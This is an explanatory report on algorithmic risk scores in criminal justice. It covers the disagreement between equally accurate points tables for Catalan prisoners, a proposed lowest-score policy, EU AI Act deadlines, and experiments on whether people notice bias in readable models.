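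Singh and Castillo ran the search from ten different starting tables. With the margin ε at 0.01, they kept 78 tables whose error-rate gaps were close to the smallest found from the same starting table. The tables differ widely in how many points they assign to each item, but two chosen at random give the same prediction 91% of the time for a randomly chosen person released in 2019.

Formulas with different inputs can make similar predictions when those inputs tend to occur in the same people. In an invented group of 1,000 prisoners, 450 have both a drug problem and criminal friends, 450 have neither, 50 have only a drug problem and 50 have only criminal friends. One scoring table labels everyone with a drug problem high risk and everyone else low risk. Another does the same for criminal friends. The two tables share no inputs, but they give the same label to 900 of the 1,000 prisoners.

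To measure agreement for one person, Singh and Castillo count the pairs of tables that give that person the same prediction:

agreement = 1 − r(K − r) / [K(K − 1)/2]

K is the number of tables, and r is the number that predict reoffending. With 78 tables, there are 3,003 pairs. If 64 tables predict reoffending and 14 don't, 64 × 14 = 896 pairs disagree and the other 70% agree.

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement as high as 91%. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on agreement for any set of models, which occurs when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. For 78 tables that are each wrong about 35% of the time, the limit is 54%. The real tables agreed far more because they mostly made their mistakes about the same people.

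So the points in one table are weak evidence of how a prison's ratings would change under another. A lawyer might reasonably object to a table that gives 9 points for lack of money, but switching to one that gives none could leave most ratings unchanged, because other items that poor prisoners tend to have would add points instead.

The average also doesn't show that the disagreement was concentrated in a minority of people. All 78 tables agreed on the ratings of nearly 70% of people. For the other 30%, or about 560 of those released in 2019, the rating depended on which table the prison adopted, and the tables' average agreement on these people was only about 70%. Most of them had totals close to the cut-off. The choice of table would also affect what a prisoner can do about his rating, since an item worth many points in one table may be worth none in another.

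Other good tables might disagree more than these 78. The searches stopped after a fixed time, without a proof that the result was the best possible, and every table had to satisfy the same rules about progress and error gaps. Singh and Castillo note that earlier studies, including some on COMPAS data, often found much more disagreement between equally accurate models. They leave open whether some other acceptable table could reverse a given person's prediction.

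### Giving each person the lowest score

For people on whom the tables disagree, Singh and Castillo propose a simple rule: calculate the score with every table and use the lowest.

risk = the smallest total that any of the 78 tables gives this person

A prisoner is then labelled high risk only if he scores as high risk on all 78 tables. The rule about progress still holds, because if no table's total can rise when he improves, neither can the smallest total.

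Their argument is partly legal. Spanish prison law calls for a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future conduct, which allows for doubt, and criminal law traditionally resolves doubt in the defendant's favour. Prisoners also can't see the formula, so they have no practical way to show that an equally good one would have rated them lower. The lowest-risk policy gives them the same rating as a successful appeal would have.

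The cost is more missed reoffenders. These are approximate counts for the 2019 releases:

| | Reoffenders missed | Non-reoffenders labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 460 | 70 |
| SLIM | 95 | 575 |
| Lowest-risk policy | 170 | 370 |

The policy wrongly labels about 200 fewer people high-risk than a single SLIM table does, but misses about 75 more who reoffend. Compared with RisCanvi, it correctly identifies about 290 more reoffenders but wrongly labels about 300 more people high-risk. A Catalan prisoner who isn't going to reoffend is therefore much more likely to be labelled high-risk under the proposed system than under the present one. Catalonia could reduce that risk by choosing a higher cut-off.

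A higher cut-off on a single table might also achieve most of what the policy does. Labelling fewer people high risk always reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and balanced accuracy barely changed (70.0% to 70.6%). Singh and Castillo compared the policy with averaging the tables, choosing one at random and taking the highest score, but not with raising the cut-off on a single table. They acknowledge that the policy works well partly because the training data lack recent non-reoffenders, which would make the tables overpredict reoffending. A single table with a higher cut-off would be easier to explain to prisoners, though they could still complain that another good table would have cleared them.

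### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

According to Singh and Castillo, the AI Act requires high-risk systems such as RisCanvi to be appropriately accurate, robust and resilient to inconsistencies. The systems must also have safeguards against feedback loops, in which a model trained on biased records produces ratings that lead to more biased records. Articles 17 and 72 require periodic evaluation once a system is in use. Eticas concluded that RisCanvi falls short of the Act's rules on transparency and human oversight.

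Those duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing the risk of reoffending, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The delay was partly meant to ensure that companies had the necessary technical standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. RisCanvi may have longer still, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line unless they significantly redesign them. Replacing the formula could therefore make the duties apply sooner.

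Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This change is already in force and should help auditors, who cannot calculate error gaps between groups without knowing which group each person belongs to.

It is less clear whether the Act covers all five RisCanvi scores. Dribia Data Research classifies the logistic regressions as artificial intelligence, but not the three formulas whose points experts set by hand. If regulators agreed, the Act's duties would not apply to the violent-reoffending score, the only one that uses nationality and sex.

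## Experiments on whether people can see bias in a readable model

Singh and Castillo's points tables for Catalonia predicted about as well as an uninterpretable model. That is a good reason to prefer the tables, provided readers notice their flaws. Since about 2018, researchers have tested how much people notice, mostly in online studies with members of the public.

The experiments measure whether people feel that a model is fair, whether they detect that it isn't, and whether they make fairer decisions with its help. These three outcomes are easy to confuse. Suppose a parole table adds points for changing address often, and people in group A move more than people in group B. One reader might think the table is fair and another might suspect the item about moving, yet both might refuse parole to the same people.

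### A race coefficient in plain view

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained a logistic regression on Broward County records to predict reoffending from age, race, the type of charge, prior convictions and juvenile convictions. Being Black added 0.177 to the total. They trained a second version on data they had altered to reduce the racial bias, which changed that coefficient to −0.036. Each of 160 online workers saw predictions from one version for six defendants and rated how fairly the software had made each one, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each worker also got one of four kinds of explanation:

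- the weight of every input, as a row of plus or minus signs;
- for each fact about the defendant, the share of past defendants like that who had the predicted outcome;
- the changes to the defendant's details that would reverse the prediction;
- the share of past defendants with the same details who had the predicted outcome.

Workers rated the original version as less fair than the altered one. They also gave lower ratings when a change of race would have reversed the prediction. This was possible only for people close to the cut-off, since a coefficient of 0.177 can raise a probability of 50% to about 54% at most.

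Of the four explanations, the list of weights is the closest to reading the model itself, but it exposed these cases less well than the explanation that showed the changes. This makes sense because the weights are the same for everyone, so a reader would have to add up a defendant's total to find out whether race had decided the prediction. The other explanation showed this directly.

A third of the workers thought using race was fair or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the original version as less fair. They may have noticed the race input as readily as everyone else, so a high fairness rating doesn't show that someone has missed a bias. Workers who already trusted machine learning gave especially high ratings when they saw the weights.

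People's answers can also depend on the question. In the experiment in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, lay participants read about two defendants with opposite risk labels and judged whether the difference was fair. Some saw only criminal history, while others also saw race, sex or age. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, the researchers concluded that a comparison of two defendants should consider sex and age but not race. Yet when asked directly, most participants wanted the model to exclude race, sex and age.

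### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people catch its mistakes, though it used apartment prices and did not test for bias. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated prices with the help of a linear regression that used either two inputs or eight. Some people saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

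People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions for ordinary apartments any more closely than people who saw no weights, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because the second and third bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

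The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, it returned for people who got no warning, but not for those who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

Courts see unusual cases too, such as the person in Broward County with 22 arrests and the lowest possible violence score. A court could ask judges to form a view before they see a score, or use software to flag unusual records. Both would be cheap, but the evidence for them comes from experiments in which lay people estimated house prices.

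### Visible gender and a hidden proxy

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 participants to predict whether people would repay small loans on time, with advice from a logistic regression. One version of the model used the applicant's gender. Another used a proxy, the applicant's university, which revealed gender when it was a women's college. The researchers had added gender and university to real loan records so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid on time. Among the applicants each participant saw, the model predicted on-time repayment for the same shares of men and women.

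Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had favoured men. Some of those with the university version also learned which colleges had mostly female students.

| What the researchers added | Input that revealed gender | Did more people recognise unfairness? | Men's and women's acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
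| Chart | Gender | Yes | Further apart |
| Chart | University | No | Further apart |
| Facts about the bias and the colleges, no chart | University | Yes | No clear change |
| The same facts, for people who already had the chart | University | Yes | Closer together |
| Chart and facts, compared with neither | University | Yes | No clear change |

In the gender version, the chart helped people detect the bias, but they then accepted fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart gave people a way to rationalise the model's predictions. Consistent with this, some participants who saw the chart wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college. Even after learning about the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

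The facts about the colleges reversed some of the chart's harm, but people given both did not make clearly more equal decisions than people given neither. Participants' decisions were still more equal than the model's in every condition.

"Fairer" here means that men and women have more similar acceptance rates. Women in these records repaid on time less often, so people who followed the model more closely made more accurate decisions but accepted men and women at less equal rates. Someone who thinks lenders should go by repayment records might not call those decisions unfair. ProPublica and Northpointe had the same disagreement about base rates. On either view, the chart alone didn't help people recognise that a university was a proxy for gender.

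Goyal and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that also found a gap between noticing bias and making fair decisions. In one, by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kuehl, explanations that highlighted protected attributes made people think a model was less fair and overrule it more often, including when overruling it made the results less fair. In the other, by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin, explanations of a biased model led people to make more unfair decisions about rental housing, even after they stopped receiving the model's advice.

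### More explanation and better explanation

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether explanations make people trust a biased model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) showed 818 non-experts different displays of how loan models had reached their predictions, and tested their comprehension with questions such as which input had mattered most. The displays that people understood best also led them to see more bias, and so to trust the models less.

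Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found that extra information increased trust in a discriminatory model. The model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's advice. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw those figures, charts of the candidate's grades and other details, and short profiles of similar candidates.

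The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and reported more trust in it than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the full rule.

The two results are compatible because the displays contained different things. Kaufman and colleagues showed people which factors led to a prediction. Correll and colleagues added true information that didn't reveal how the model worked, and they never showed the rule, which would have fitted in one sentence. Their experiment is evidence against surrounding a score with reassuring statistics, but not against publishing its formula. An agency that prints a points table next to pages of accuracy figures does both, and Correll and colleagues didn't test that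 combination.

Changing how a model is displayed can also change how much people trust it. Kaufman and colleagues found that making a model less biased raised trust by 0.44 of a standard deviation, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Redesigning the display so that people perceived less bias, without changing the model, raised trust by 0.19. A vendor could therefore get a little under half the gain in trust without making its model fairer.

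### A bias chart for parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a task closer to criminal justice. The researchers asked 48 members of the American public to grant or deny parole to invented candidates based on the COMPAS data. Participants decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The advice was right half the time, and the researchers generated the charts with random numbers.

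For each participant, they measured the gap between accuracy for Black candidates and accuracy for white ones. The average gap shrank across the three conditions, and they credit the chart with making decisions fairer. But participants also made more decisions in each successive condition, and a gap based on more decisions is less affected by luck. The last row of this table gives the average gap to expect by chance from participants who are right 60% of the time about both groups, roughly the accuracy in the study:

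| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gap in accuracy by race, in percentage points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance could produce the whole pattern. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but the last row suggests they did. On this measure, the study doesn't show that the chart made anyone fairer, or even that participants were biased to begin with. A repeat with the same number of decisions in each condition would be a much better test.

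Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants correctly read the amount of bias from the chart 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. They also found the version with the chart harder to use.

### What reviews conclude

Reviews of the wider research disagree about how much explanations help fairness. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) says that explainability "strongly supports" fairness. In one of its examples, researchers applied LIME, a technique that explains individual predictions, to models that predicted juvenile reoffending. They found that the models relied mostly on facts that could not change. The review treats this as a discovery of bias, but a model can rely on such facts without treating racial groups differently.

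*Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that discuss explainability also discuss fairness. This overlap shows how widely people expect explanations to help with fairness, but it isn't evidence that they do. The paper adds that many critics think explanation techniques lack the functions needed to detect bias.

In their 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard point out that a model can pass the usual fairness tests on its results while weighing the same facts differently for different groups. In their example, a lender approves two applicants who differ only in their group, but debt counts more heavily against one of them. A reader could rule this out if the model is a single points table that applies to everyone. Popoola and Sheppard also ask whether all groups are equally able to understand an explanation and act on it, and say that no existing measure captures this. Publishing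 a table doesn't make that ability equal, since only some defendants will have a lawyer who can explain it.

### Would trained auditors do better?

None of the experiments above tested judges, lawyers or professional auditors. Trained auditors, who would be expected to audit risk scores instead of the public, would plausibly do better than the participants because they would have data, software and more than a few minutes, but the evidence for this is indirect.

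Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their own model's weights, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed their misleading apartments around that flaw. They say this would have been harder with a closed model. The formula therefore helped experts who were looking for a weakness, but it made ordinary users less likely to correct the resulting error.

The loan experiment also suggests that access to data matters. People who already had the chart recognised the bias more often and made more equal decisions once they were told which colleges were linked to women. An auditor with defendants' records could find that kind of link without being told.

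*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) includes a small study in which explanations helped people detect bias in models that flag hate speech. People looked at explanations of individual predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on race. With some types of explanation, their ratings corresponded closely to a measure of the model's actual unfairness.

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that professional experience made no clear difference to how well people spotted bias. In the study, 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers saw a dashboard of fairness results for a system that suggests job vacancies. Participants chose a trait, such as age, and named the group that fared worst. This was easier than finding bias in a formula, because the dashboard had already calculated the results for each group. Even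 so, only 42 of the 70 answered correctly, while 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong.

The human-resources staff did no better than the job seekers, and more years of experience did not improve their results. Younger participants and those who spent longer on the task were more likely to be right. The median score on a test of how the fairness measures worked was 40% before participants used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Those who already knew about such measures felt they understood the dashboard much better, but their test scores were at most slightly higher. Human-resources staff are not trained auditors, but an employer might well ask them to oversee such a system.

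Technical training doesn't guarantee a correct reading either. Correll and colleagues cite research in which self-described AI experts habitually misread explanations.

Trained people can find real faults, as Hester and Labrecque did when they audited PATTERN's points. But published audits include only the faults that somebody caught, and trained analysts on both sides of the COMPAS dispute missed the extra reoffenders in ProPublica's file.

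An experiment could measure how often auditors miss flaws in a points table. Researchers could plant the flaws, as Liu and Yang did with the clinical models they gave to GPT-6 Astra. Some auditors would get only the table, and others would also get records of the people it had scored.
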